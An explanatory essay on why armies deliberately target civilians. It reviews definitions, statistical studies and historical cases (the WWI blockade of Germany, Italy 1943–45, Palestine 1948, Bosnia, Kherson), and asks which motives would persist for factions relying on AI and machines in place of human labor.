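# Why armies deliberately kill civilians in war, and which reasons would remain without a need for human labor

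## What counts as deliberate killing of civilians in war

Civilian victimization is a wartime strategy that intentionally targets civilians, or harms them without distinguishing them from fighters. Armies and armed groups have carried it out by bombing cities, blockading food, massacring villagers and driving whole populations from their homes. The laws of war forbid it, and it is unclear whether it usually works. Political scientists have long asked why it is so common, and most now think leaders choose it because they expect to gain something, such as a quicker victory, land with fewer people on it, or a guerrilla movement without supporters. Many of those gains depend on what civilians do for one side or the other as workers, taxpayers, recruits and informants, so it is unclear how many of the reasons would remain if machines did the work and the fighting.

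Uppsala University's yearly conflict data release, *UCDP* (2026), put deaths from "one-sided violence", meaning armed attacks on civilians, at about 76,500 for 2025. That is more than five times the figure for 2024 and the highest since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide. Sollenberg and Öberg (2025) reported that one-sided violence had already risen sharply in 2024. The main reason for the jump in 2025 was that the paramilitary Sudan Founding Alliance reportedly massacred civilians after capturing El Fasher, a city in Sudan's Darfur region. One-sided violence accounted for roughly three in ten of the around 244,600 deaths from all organized violence that year.

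### Terms and thresholds

Researchers define deliberate killing of civilians differently, which explains some apparent disagreements between studies. Under the Uppsala rule, set out in *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026), a government or a group that has announced a name for itself must use armed force against civilians and kill at least 25 of them in a calendar year. Sticks, stones, fire and water all count as arms. Civilians are unarmed people who do not actively serve in the security forces or an armed group. Uppsala's coders exclude people whom a government kills in its own prisons, as well as members of parliament, governors and councillors, whom they treat as representatives of the state.

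For each actor and year, the coders give a low, a best and a high estimate, and they use the best one to decide whether to include the actor in the data. When they cannot tell which report is most reliable, they normally take the lower number, so 76,500 is a cautious figure. It probably also excludes most deaths from hunger in besieged towns, which do not clearly count as deaths from "armed force", even though starving a town is an old form of civilian victimization.

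The political scientist Alexander Downes uses a broader concept, "civilian victimization," which is harder to count. It covers direct targeting of civilians and also military strategies that fail to discriminate between combatants and civilians, according to *Targeting Civilians in War and Killing Civilians* (Kinsella 2008), a review of books by Downes and Hugo Slim. Downes looks for it in interstate wars from 1816 to 2003, and he identifies cases by the strategy a belligerent followed, without requiring a fixed number of deaths.

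Mass killing is the intentional killing of civilians on a very large scale. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, whose work on guerrilla war made the term standard in this field, require at least 50,000 intentional deaths within five years. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group that the US government funded to study and forecast political crises, keeps a list of genocides and "politicides" (campaigns to destroy a group because of its political opposition). The list has no minimum death toll. Its coders look for a sustained policy that kills a substantial part of a group, and then grade each year's deaths on a scale whose lowest category is under 300.

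Suppose a militia in a civil war kills 400 villagers in one week and then stops. Uppsala would record this as one-sided violence. Valentino and his coauthors would not count it as a mass killing, the Task Force very likely would not count it as a politicide, and Downes's data would exclude it because they cover only interstate wars. The causes found for campaigns with 50,000 victims may do little to explain the militia's killings.

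According to Kinsella, Slim regards the category "civilian" as deeply ambiguous, because people take part in economic, political and military activities that are hard to sort into civilian and combatant. A farmer who feeds guerrillas is unarmed and belongs to no army, so the farmer is a civilian under Uppsala's rule. The army hunting those guerrillas may not regard the farmer as a civilian, and a good deal of killing starts from that disagreement.

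### Deliberate, indiscriminate, accidental

An attack on civilians is deliberate when the attacker means to hit them. It is indiscriminate when the attacker does not aim at a particular military target, or uses weapons that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be contained. Accidental harm includes deaths from error as well as collateral damage, the usual term for deaths that soldiers foresee as a side effect of striking a real military target. International law forbids deliberate and indiscriminate attacks. It permits collateral deaths if they are not excessive compared with the military gain the attacker expects.

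These categories are hard to apply. On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The fullest public account is Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the toll between 157 and 168. The school shared a walled compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. A US official told the Associated Press that an American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets did not know.

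Outdated targeting data was the likely explanation for the school strike from early on, and two sources gave it to Reuters (2026) within two weeks. AI's role is less settled. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, targeting and command software that helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. By late November, press reports summarized in O'Connor's (2026) *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* cited outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had still not released its own findings. The accounts that blame people and those that blame AI may conflict less than they seem to, since people have to keep the target data current and check what the software proposes.

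Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, reports both President Trump's remark in June that "nobody did that on purpose" and a UN fact-finding mission's conclusion that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. According to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission's experts also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from an attack on the base. Yet the war crime they named was launching an *indiscriminate* attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, an article on the anti-war site Antiwar.com, quotes their reasoning that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The White House and the State Department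 rejected the findings.

Most of this can be true at once. Someone probably meant to hit that building, but nothing public shows that anyone meant to kill schoolchildren. "Intentionally targeted" is therefore accurate about the building but misleading if it is taken to mean the pupils. Even without intending to kill them, commanders may have been reckless, which in law means being aware of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. A former official in the Pentagon office that worked on protecting civilians told the Associated Press that its list of sites not to strike was well known to be out of date. If commanders knew that and still struck targets at such a pace, the charge of recklessness is stronger, even if no one wanted to kill a child. On present evidence, Minab falls somewhere between indiscriminate attack and grave error, and outside the deliberate killing that theories of civilian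 victimization mostly try to explain.

People still disputed the intent behind Minab nine months later, despite video, satellite images, American press coverage and a UN inquiry. Researchers usually have far less evidence about a massacre in Darfur or a nineteenth-century siege.

The datasets have this problem too. In *New Statistics on Civilian Targeting*, Carpenter (2011) discussed a study in which Michael Spagat and collaborators combined Uppsala's files to separate intentional killing from other civilian deaths. Carpenter thought this was a large step forward, but pointed out that the study's "battle-related" category still mixed collateral deaths, which can be lawful, with deaths from indiscriminate attacks, which are unlawful. A strike like Minab would probably fall into that category. So a count of one-sided violence leaves out the part of what Downes means by civilian victimization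 where intent is most disputed.

### From hatred to strategy

Most political scientists who study genocide, mass killing and terrorism today think that powerful people organize such violence mainly to reach political or military goals. They disagree about which goals matter most and when large-scale killing becomes likely, and some give much more weight to ideology than others do. Early writers tended to treat the violence as irrational or random, or as the product of ancient hatreds between peoples.

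In the study that Carpenter describes, 61% of the formally organized actors in armed conflicts between 2002 and 2007 did not deliberately target civilians, which is one reason to take the newer view seriously. (Some of them may have killed a few, because Uppsala's yearly data code an actor that kills fewer than 25 civilians as having killed none.) Hatred and disorder are common in war, so if they were enough by themselves to cause such killing, it would be hard to explain why most actors refrained. Hatred may still help leaders recruit killers or pick victims, but something else has to account for the difference between those who kill civilians and those who don't.

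The killing is instrumental if leaders expect it to serve a purpose, even if they are wrong. An army can kill thousands of people and defeat its own purpose by doing so.

### What a comparison of many wars can show

Much of the evidence on motives comes from regressions across wars. A researcher lists many belligerents, notes for each whether it victimized civilians, and notes features of the belligerent and its war. Was it a war of attrition, that is, a long and costly one in which each side tries to wear the other down? Did the belligerent want to annex territory? Was it a democracy? A common form is the logistic regression:

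log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · attrition + b₂ · annexation + b₃ · democracy

Here p is the probability that the belligerent victimizes civilians, and each feature equals 1 if present and 0 if absent. The researcher finds the values of b that best fit the record. If b₁ were 1 (an invented figure), a war of attrition would multiply the odds of victimization by about 2.7 with the other features held fixed, raising a 20% chance of attacking civilians to about 40%. This method lets researchers test rival explanations on the same cases. For example, they can check whether democracies attack civilians less often than dictatorships do in equally long wars, which a history of one war cannot show.

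The most obvious of several reasons for caution is the small number of cases. The usual lists contain only about a hundred interstate wars since 1816. Many of the belligerents come from the two world wars, and allies in the same war influence one another, so there are even fewer independent cases. With so few, recoding a handful of wars can change a result.

Death counts are uncertain, and the errors are unlikely to be random, because governments that kill civilians also close borders and cut communications. A few enormous events also dominate the totals, as El Fasher did in 2025. A yes-or-no measure of victimization avoids some of these problems but treats small and vast atrocities alike.

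The main difficulty is that researchers cannot observe motives directly. They have to infer a motive, such as desperation, from a circumstance, such as a long war. Spagat and collaborators found that actors who took part in conflict for three or more years were more likely to have targeted civilians than those who took part for one year. Desperation could explain this, but so could the greater number of opportunities in three years. Killing civilians may also harden the other side and prolong the war. War aims raise a similar problem. If a historian infers that a state wanted land partly because it expelled the inhabitants, a correlation between wanting land and expelling inhabitants is partly built into the data.

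For these reasons the better studies combine statistics with case histories, in which letters, orders and minutes sometimes show what leaders thought they were doing. Downes does this, and Kinsella credits him with having "decisively" shown that desperation to win and to reduce one's own losses drives civilian victimization. "Decisively" is a strong word for what a century or two of wars can establish, but the combination of methods is much more persuasive than the regression alone. In *Violence Against Civilians During Armed Conflict*, a review of the field, Balcells and Stanton (2021) ask researchers to look at five levels: international, domestic, subnational, organizational and individual. A regression with one row for each belligerent in each war covers at most the first two, so it can't explain why soldiers burned one village and spared the next.

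### Factions that would not need people

An AI-empowered faction is a state, a group or an AI system that relies on AI and machines for most of its fighting and production. None exists yet. The United States used AI to find targets in Iran, but people still staffed its forces, paid for the war and voted on the politicians who ran it. O'Connor writes that Trump and Vice President Vance have both acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's defeat in the November midterms.

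Faster targeting could increase civilian deaths even if motives stayed the same. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target and that this will lead to mistakes. Such mistakes could become civilian victimization if a government knew its system's error rate and kept using the system anyway. This danger is separate from the question of whether a faction with no use for human labor would have reasons to kill civilians on purpose.

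Ending the need for human labor could lead armies to kill more civilians or fewer. Rulers would have less reason to keep people alive if they no longer needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. But armies would also have less reason to attack an enemy's civilians, who feed its army, build its weapons and hide its guerrillas. If machines did all of that, an army trying to stop a city's factories would no longer need to bomb the people who live there. The overall effect depends on which motives have driven the killing so far, and on how much each motive depended on what people could do.

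## Desperation in long wars of attrition

Governments often go to war with a plan to beat the enemy's army quickly. While the plan is working, they have little reason to attack civilians, because doing so diverts ships, shells and aircraft from the main battle and can turn neutral countries against them. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes 2006) argues that this changes when the war becomes one of attrition. Casualties mount and neither side can break through, so leaders grow more anxious both to win and to stop losing their own soldiers. These aims conflict as long as the only way to win is to send more infantry against enemy positions. Starving or bombing the enemy's population appears to achieve both, because it keeps up the pressure and far fewer of the attacker's own troops die.

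The pressure could work in two ways. Civilian suffering might persuade the enemy government to give up, perhaps because it fears a revolt, which is called coercive victimization. Suffering might also reduce the enemy's ability to fight, since hungry workers produce fewer shells and less grain. To attack civilians, leaders need only believe one of these will happen. Researchers still dispute whether such attacks usually help the attacker, and *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, an article on the site Political Violence at a Glance, mentions findings on both sides.

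As Kinsella points out, desperation does not depend on what a state wanted when the war began. A government with modest aims can end up starving a city because of how the fighting went, whereas one that wants to annex land may plan from the start to remove the inhabitants. The theory therefore predicts that attacks on civilians should begin, or get worse, after a state loses hope of a quick win. According to Kinsella, Downes finds that they do get worse as wars go on. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas had expected the opposite, reasoning that armies learn over time whom to target and so harm fewer bystanders.

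### Two datasets of wars between states

Downes tested the theory on a dataset of interstate wars since 1816. Each state in a war has its own entry, so one side can be counted as victimizing civilians even if its enemy is not. The dataset includes estimates of civilian deaths and judgments about intent, which Carpenter used in *Tallying Collateral Damage* to estimate how many civilians had died by accident. For the main analysis, Downes coded both victimization and attrition as yes or no, and left out states that had no means of killing enemy civilians. Wars of attrition and plans to annex territory both helped to predict victimization after accounting for other factors, but according to Kinsella, cultural or racial differences from the enemy did not.

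*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco 2006) reached a similar result on attrition with different data. It covers all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003 and estimates how many civilians each side killed on purpose. It measures each strategy by the share of the war in which a side used it. The Boers, for instance, scored 70 percent for guerrilla warfare because they fought the British conventionally from October 1899 until July 1900 and then as guerrillas until May 1902. States that fought wars of attrition or counterinsurgency killed significantly more civilians than other states, as did states with expansive war aims and states that fought long wars.

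The result for duration could reflect opportunity as easily as desperation. But duration and strategy were only moderately correlated in these data, at 0.37, where 1 is a perfect match. Some states that tried to fight a war of attrition lost quickly or made peace early. Valentino and colleagues could therefore include both duration and strategy in the same regression, and strategy still mattered. They also got consistent results when they dropped the two world wars.

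Their explanation is somewhat broader than desperation, though. They argue that states kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage war production, and a government could expect that on the first day of a war. One has to look at the history of a particular war to tell whether a government was desperate or merely calculating.

### The blockade of Germany

Downes's 2006 article therefore adds a history of the British blockade of Germany in the First World War. When the war began in August 1914, the Royal Navy set out to cut Germany's overseas trade. Britain at first claimed the right to stop weapons and other war materials, and to stop food only if it was going to the German state or its armed forces. The armies were still moving, and many Europeans expected a short war. By the end of the year, the Western Front had settled into trenches that neither side could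 break through.

In February 1915 Germany announced that its submarines would sink merchant ships around Britain. The following month Britain declared that it would stop all goods going to or from Germany, including food for civilians. Prime Minister H. H. Asquith told Parliament that legal niceties would not hold the government back. Winston Churchill, who ran the Admiralty until May 1915, later wrote that Britain had treated all of Germany as a besieged fortress and had openly tried to starve its people, including children, into submission. By early 1916 Britain had created a separate ministry for the blockade.

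The timing fits Downes's theory, since Britain widened the blockade within months of the stalemate. It also fits retaliation, the reason Britain gave in public. British naval planners had been studying economic pressure on Germany for years before the war, so desperation probably explains why ministers dropped the limits on blocking food better than it explains why there was a blockade. Downes claims only that the case supports the plausibility of the mechanism, which seems about right.

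Hunger was worst in the winter of 1916–17, which Germans called the Turnip Winter because many of them had to eat turnips. At the end of the war, the German government put civilian deaths from the blockade at 763,000. Another estimate, which excludes deaths from the influenza pandemic, is around 500,000.

The blockade did not cause all of that hunger. Bad weather had ruined the harvest, and the German army had taken horses and farm workers from the land. Explosives factories were using nitrogen that farmers needed for fertilizer. In *Victims of War*, the military historian Hew Strachan (2008) makes this a main complaint against Downes's later book on the subject. He writes that Downes blames the blockade alone for the fall in German food production and overlooks how badly the Germans managed their own supplies. He also objects that Downes attributes all the excess civilian deaths, many of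 them from tuberculosis, to malnutrition.

These objections lower the number of deaths for which Britain was responsible, but they do less to weaken the claim about motive. British leaders chose a policy they hoped would make Germans go hungry, and German mistakes made the hunger worse. The shortage of farm labor even helps explain why the policy looked promising. Germany needed the same men to fight and to grow food, so each sack of grain the British navy kept out was hard to replace.

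The Allies had turned to hunger as a weapon during a stalemate, but they kept the blockade going after the armistice of November 1918 and fully lifted it only in July 1919, after Germany had signed the peace treaty. In those last months they wanted to make Germany accept their terms. They could no longer have been trying to save soldiers in the trenches, because the fighting was over.

### Democracies and their voters

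Britain was a parliamentary state with elections and a free press, though many adults could not yet vote. *Restraint or Propellant?* (Downes 2007) examined how many civilians states killed in interstate wars between 1900 and 2003, and found little sign that democracies were more reluctant than other states to kill them. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. They killed more when fighting wars of attrition, and in those wars they killed about as many civilians as autocracies did, or perhaps more.

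Downes's explanation is that elected leaders answer to their own voters, who do not include enemy civilians. A prime minister who loses a war, or wins it with half a million soldiers dead, may expect to lose office, but may face little punishment from voters for starving people in another country. By making leaders more careful with their own soldiers' lives, elections could therefore make them less careful with the lives of foreign civilians.

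Downes found only qualified support for this argument. If elected leaders feared heavy losses that much, they should choose wars they can win quickly and with few civilian deaths, but the data did not show that they do. Dictators may also have strong reasons to try anything to avoid defeat. Valentino and colleagues cite the political scientist Hein Goemans, who found that democratic leaders were more likely to lose power after losing a major war, but that leaders of semi-repressive regimes were more likely to be exiled or executed.

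Strachan suggests instead that democracies target civilians because they believe ordinary people can overthrow tyrants. British propaganda in the First World War distinguished between the German people and the Kaiser, and Britain hoped the blockade would lead hungry Germans to revolt. The Allies believed this had happened in 1918 and hoped for it again when they bombed Germany in 1944. If Strachan is right, how democracies see the enemy's government matters more than their own leaders' fear of voters. But the two explanations are compatible, since a British minister in 1915 could easily have feared voters and also hoped for a German revolt.

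Valentino and colleagues studied the same years and found no evidence that a state's type of government affected how many civilians it killed. They also found that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions, the main treaties on the conduct of war, killed no fewer civilians than states that had not. This was also true of democracies that had signed and of wars in which both sides had signed.

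The results on democracy seem to conflict because they measure different things. Downes's most striking result concerns whether deaths passed a threshold of 50,000. Valentino and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of deaths, so that a few enormous cases would not dominate the results. In an invented example, eight of ten democracies kill no one and the other two kill 100,000 people each, while ten dictatorships kill about ten people each. Both groups average about 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, but only the two democracies pass 50,000. The real record may be similar, since a few powerful democracies starved or bombed enemy populations in the world wars.

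Power may matter more than elections do. Britain had the navy to blockade a continent, and the United States had the bombers to burn Japanese cities in 1944 and 1945. Most dictatorships had no such navy or bombers. Valentino and colleagues kept weak states in their data and adjusted for the balance of military strength. They objected to Downes's decision in 2006 to drop states that could not have killed civilians, because this ability is hard to judge objectively. A researcher who knows that a state killed many civilians will naturally conclude that it was able to.

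The evidence that democracies kill more civilians than dictatorships is weak. There is even weaker evidence that democracies can be relied on to kill fewer in a long war, as both Downes and Valentino's team agree.

### Moving front lines in Italy

In *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri (2019) studied when and where German troops and Italian Fascist forces killed civilians in Italy from 1943 to 1945. These forces were fighting the Allied armies while also fighting Italian partisans behind their own lines. They killed 9,977 civilians, according to the historical database the study uses.

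The front in Italy was stable south of Rome for months, until the Gustav Line, a German defensive line, collapsed in the late spring of 1944. The Germans then retreated quickly north to the Gothic Line, in the mountains between Florence and Bologna, where the front settled again between September and December.

Costalli and colleagues divided the country into squares 25 kilometers wide and counted the civilians killed in each square in each month. They compared the area between the two lines, which the retreating army passed through, with the far north, which the front did not reach until the end of the war. While the front was stable, squares between the lines had 0.304 more killings a month than squares in the north. During the retreat they had 2.958 more. The estimated effect of the moving front is the change in that gap:

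2.958 − 0.304 = 2.654 more civilians killed per square per month

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of constant differences between the two areas and of changes that affected both equally. It assumes that killing would otherwise have followed the same trend in both areas. The effect shrank only slightly, to about 2.4, when Costalli and colleagues compared squares with similar terrain and similar left-wing votes in 1921, and it stayed there when they accounted for partisan bases. Killing fell sharply when the front settled at the Gothic Line. The decline was largest near the front, with a drop of about 17 deaths per square per month within 25 kilometers, compared with about 11 within 75 kilometers.

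The violence was more uneven than these averages suggest. German soldiers killed 394 civilians at Sant'Anna di Stazzema on August 12, 1944, and 770 people, nearly all of them civilians, around Marzabotto between September 29 and October 5. The two massacres together account for more than a tenth of the national total. The regressions explain only 3 to 5 percent of the variation between squares and months, so they don't account for most of what determined a particular village's fate.

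Costalli and colleagues attribute the pattern to the vulnerability of retreating troops. These troops lose their informants and secure supply routes, cannot tell partisans from villagers, and fear that villagers will report their positions to the advancing enemy. In October 1943, near the town of Caiazzo, German soldiers saw flares from a farmhouse close to their command post. A lieutenant assumed that the people there were signaling to the Allies and had 22 of them shot, including women and children.

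Costalli and colleagues present vulnerability as an alternative to desperation, and their findings count against a simple version of Downes's theory. If German soldiers had killed civilians because defeat was approaching, the killing should have kept rising. But it fell in the last months of 1944, when Germany's position was worse than in the summer. Costalli and colleagues accept that desperation may explain the violence of April 1945, in the last weeks of the war.

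But Downes is mainly explaining the decisions of governments that hope to make an enemy give up. Nobody in the German command can have expected the deaths of Italian villagers to make Britain and the United States surrender. A stalemate is also a failure for an attacker, who then has a reason to look for some other way to win. The Germans in Italy had less reason to do so, because they were trying to hold a line and that winter they were holding it. The Italian evidence does rule out the idea that armies in general kill more civilians the closer they come to losing.

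### Stronger armies

Chae (2025), in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, argues that better-equipped troops kill fewer civilians only under some governments. Well-supplied soldiers have less need to rob villages, and their officers can control them more easily. Good intelligence helps soldiers tell fighters from civilians. But artillery and organization also make killing easier for a government that wants certain civilians dead or does not care whether they live.

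Chae contrasts the wars in Somalia and Sri Lanka. Somalia's transitional government was losing control of Mogadishu in 2008 when its forces shelled residential areas indiscriminately and killed civilians at close range, and observers attributed this to the government's weakness. Sri Lanka's army was far stronger. In 2009 the government spent about $151,000 per soldier, against about $2,000 in Somalia, and was winning its war against the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group, but its forces still shelled Tamil civilians heavily. Desperation is a plausible explanation for the attacks on civilians in Somalia but a poor one for those in Sri Lanka.

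To see which case is more typical, Chae examined conflicts between 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011. The outcome was whether the government had committed one-sided violence in a given year. Military capacity was an index based on the number of troops, total military spending and spending per soldier. By itself it had no clear association with killing. An association appeared when Chae let the effect vary with how democratic the state was, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main model, a rise in capacity changes the log-odds of killing in proportion to:

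16.2 − 21.8 × democracy

Greater capacity makes killing more likely in dictatorships, but the effect becomes negative about three quarters of the way up the scale from dictatorship to democracy. Raising capacity from its average by one standard deviation made killing about 28 percentage points more likely in a full dictatorship and about 9 points less likely in a full democracy. The same increase made killing about 16 points more likely where the rebels were linked to an ethnic group shut out of political power, and about 6 points less likely where no such group was involved. *Military Empowerment and Civilian Targeting in Civil War*, a theoretical paper, also finds that strengthening one side has two opposite effects on civilian deaths.

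A difference in victims may explain why Chae's result for democracies differs from that of Downes's 2007 article, in which democracies were more likely to kill over 50,000 people. Chae studies governments that kill people in their own country, many of whom can vote or have relatives who can, while Downes studies governments that kill foreigners. If leaders spare the people who can punish them, elections should protect citizens at home but do little for civilians on the enemy's side. Chae's finding about excluded ethnic groups fits this explanation, since they live in the country but have little say in who runs it.

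### Where desperation does not arise

In *Targeting Civilians in War*, Downes argues that the United States and its allies did not target civilians in the Gulf War of 1991 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003, though civilians died in both. They beat much weaker armies so quickly, he argues, that they could win without giving up their norms. It is uncertain whether they would show the same restraint against a stronger enemy. Strachan adds that sensible democratic leaders do not knowingly start long and bloody wars, and that those of the early twentieth century kept fighting because they thought their core values were at stake. A government that can accept a draw can get out of a stalemate without starving civilians.

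Desperation therefore leads armies to kill civilians only when they suffer painful losses and cannot break the front with ordinary attacks. Kinsella notes that for Downes, the losses leaders want to reduce include money and reputation as well as lives. A state that sent machines to fight in place of soldiers would have less reason to become desperate, but it still could.

Leaders must also believe that civilian suffering will make the enemy concede or weaken it. Britain had grounds for believing this about Germany in 1915, because Germany imported part of its food, its army was taking men off the farms, and its people might turn against the Kaiser. A government can be just as desperate when its enemy neither fears its own people nor depends on their work, but starving those people would not help it win.

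## Seizing land and removing the people who live on it

A government that fights to annex land will have to rule the people who live there if it wins. Downes argues that such a government sees those people as a danger. During the war they live behind the attacker's lines, where they can cut supply roads, shelter enemy fighters and report troop movements. After the war they may rebel, or support a neighboring state that claims the land. Expelling them, or killing enough of them that the rest leave, removes both dangers.

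The desire to seize land and remove its residents, unlike desperation, exists before a war begins, so an army can start killing civilians on the first day and while it is winning. The killing is also likely to be concentrated in the districts the attacker wants to keep, and to target people for belonging to the group it wants to remove, regardless of what they have done.

### Coercion and elimination

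Downes and the political scientist Kathryn McNabb Cochran distinguish coercive victimization, such as the blockade of Germany, from eliminationist victimization, which kills or expels civilians to remove them from a territory. The two can look alike, but the victims of a coercive campaign are something like hostages, and the attacker has a reason to stop once the enemy concedes. Surrender protects civilians much less in an eliminationist campaign, because the attacker objects to their presence.

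Attackers normally have to be advancing to carry out an eliminationist campaign, because soldiers must reach a village to force its people out and then stay to stop them from coming back. People who flee shelling often return when it ends. By contrast, the Royal Navy could keep food from Hamburg without landing in Germany. Coercive violence therefore tends to come from armies that are stuck, and eliminationist violence from armies that are advancing. This makes it hard to judge whether killing civilians helps to win wars. States that expelled populations often won, but many were already winning when the expulsions began.

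### What the data on annexation show

Downes linked the victimization of civilians to a state's intention to conquer and annex land, which a state can have even if it loses the war. Researchers have to infer that intention from documents and conduct, and an expulsion is itself good evidence that a government wanted the land.

Forced displacement is imperfect evidence that an army wants land. In *Guilt by Location*, Lichtenheld shows that armies in civil wars often uproot people to sort and identify them, with no plan to remove them permanently. An army may order everyone out of the hills and into a guarded town, then treat whoever stays in the hills as an enemy. Counting every forced movement of people as a land grab would therefore overstate the effect of annexation.

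The aim of annexing land is also far from enough to make a government attack civilians. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023), a study of colonial wars, uses Downes's data on interstate wars for comparison. About 31 percent of the states in those wars victimized civilians, but the share was under 6 percent in the nineteenth century (two of only 35 cases) and 37.5 percent in the twentieth. European and American governments annexed a great deal of territory from other states in the nineteenth century, and it seems that most did so without a strategy of attacking civilians. Nationalism is one plausible reason for the change. Once many people believed that land belongs to the nation living on it, people of another nationality living on annexed land became a lasting argument for giving it back.

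### Palestine, 1947–49

The main case of annexation in Downes's book is the war that led to the founding of Israel. Strachan criticizes the book severely, but he thinks its argument about this war is stronger than its argument about the blockade of Germany.

In November 1947 the United Nations General Assembly voted to divide British-ruled Palestine into a Jewish state and an Arab state. The proposed Jewish state would have had about 500,000 Jews and more than 400,000 Arabs. Jewish leaders accepted the plan, Arab leaders rejected it, and the two communities began fighting almost at once. Arab villages overlooking the roads that Jewish convoys used were an immediate military problem for the Jewish side. The large Arab minority was also a long-term problem, because the new state might not stay Jewish, or might face a revolt whenever its neighbors attacked.

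Until the end of March 1948 the Haganah, the main Jewish militia, was mostly on the defensive and lost many convoys on the way to Jerusalem. In April it went on the attack, following a plan its commanders had finished on March 10. The *Text of Plan Dalet (Plan D)* (1948), which Palquest publishes, gives the plan's objective as gaining control of the areas of the Jewish state and defending its borders and the Jewish settlements beyond them. The plan allowed commanders to destroy villages that would be hard to hold. If a village resisted, they were to expel its people across the border; otherwise they were to garrison it.

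By the end of the war more than 700,000 Palestinians had left or been driven out, and around 150,000 remained in what had become Israel. They left for different reasons in different places. On April 9, 1948, two smaller Jewish militias killed about a hundred people in the village of Deir Yassin, and the news frightened Arabs across the country. In Haifa, later that month, local Arab leaders chose evacuation over the Haganah's truce terms, although the city's Jewish mayor asked people to stay. In July, Israeli forces captured the towns of Lydda and Ramle and expelled nearly everyone, at least 50,000 people. Yitzhak Rabin, later Israel's prime minister, signed an order to drive out Lydda's inhabitants quickly and without regard to age. Many had to walk in the summer heat, and Arab chroniclers wrote that hundreds of children died on the way from thirst and disease.

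Israel's official 1959 history of the war claimed that the people of Lydda had broken the terms of their surrender and were glad of the chance to leave. Few historians would defend that claim now. Historians still disagree about how far Israeli leaders intended the exodus as a whole. In *The 1948 Ethnic Cleansing of Palestine*, Pappé argues that it was a planned expulsion. His evidence includes the "Village Files", a project that collected maps and intelligence on every Arab village between 1940 and 1947. He also cites a series of military plans, ending with Plan Dalet, that were drawn up under a group of fewer than a dozen men around David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister.

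In *The birth of the Palestinian refugee problem*, Morris draws on Israeli, British and American documents and finds that fear, fighting, local Arab decisions and expulsion orders all contributed to the exodus. On this view, the exodus resulted from the war and followed no master plan. Critics reply that Zionist leaders had discussed "transfer", meaning the removal of the Arab population, for years before 1948, and that it is artificial to treat these discussions as unconnected to Plan Dalet.

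Much of the dispute is about what the preparations prove. Files on every village would be useful for expelling people, but any militia that expected a civil war would have wanted them too. Plan Dalet permitted expulsion from villages that resisted, but its clause on garrisons implied that some Arabs would stay. Nazareth surrendered in July 1948, and its Arab residents stayed after the Canadian officer in command refused to drive them out. Their staying is hard to reconcile with a fixed order to remove everyone, though the expulsion from Lydda is equally hard to see as an accident of war.

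Downes's mechanism requires only that leaders wanted the land and regarded the people on it as a threat, and there is good evidence of both. It does not require a master plan. The most telling decision may be the Israeli government's refusal, in the summer of 1948, to let the refugees return, whatever had made them leave. This decision involved no shooting, but it made their removal permanent, including for people who had left Haifa against the mayor's wishes.

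The timing supports Downes only in part. Large-scale expulsion began when Jewish forces went on the offensive, not when the fighting started in November 1947, as one would expect if only an advancing army can clear land. But they went on the offensive partly because they were losing the battle for the roads, so desperation probably also contributed. The conduct of Arab forces also supports the link between advancing and expulsion. They captured much less territory, but no Jews remained in the places they took, such as the Jewish Quarter of Jerusalem's Old City.

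### Bosnia, 1992

The timing is clearer in Bosnia. When the country left Yugoslavia in the spring of 1992, its Muslims, Serbs and Croats lived thoroughly mixed together, and Bosnian Serb leaders wanted a continuous territory of their own. Their forces were much better armed than their opponents and took well over half the country within months. Apart from the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995, they killed and expelled the most civilians during those months, when they were clearly not desperate.

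Before the war, about 49,000 Muslims lived in Prijedor, a northwestern district where they outnumbered Serbs. Serb forces took over the town at the end of April and ordered non-Serbs to hang white sheets from their homes. Even after people complied, the Serb authorities sent thousands to camps, where guards murdered many of them. By the middle of 1993, only around 6,000 Muslims were left in the district. This violence would have added little to a campaign of coercion, because the people in Prijedor had already given in.

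### Drones over Kherson

Russia captured the southern Ukrainian city of Kherson in March 2022, declared the whole Kherson region part of Russia that September, and had to withdraw from the city in November. The front has since followed the Dnipro River, with Ukraine holding the right bank and Russia the left. Russian troops on the left bank fly small drones across the river, and live video from the drones lets the pilots see whether a target is a soldier or a woman on a bicycle.

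The main evidence comes from the UN Human Rights Council's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine. According to JURIST's *UN investigators*, the Commission reported in May 2025 that Russian forces had systematically attacked civilians on the right bank since July 2024, killing roughly 150 people. It concluded that these killings were murder as a crime against humanity, a category that covers widespread or systematic attacks on a civilian population. It also found war crimes, including "outrages upon dignity" for the hundreds of videos of victims that Telegram channels close to the drone units had published.

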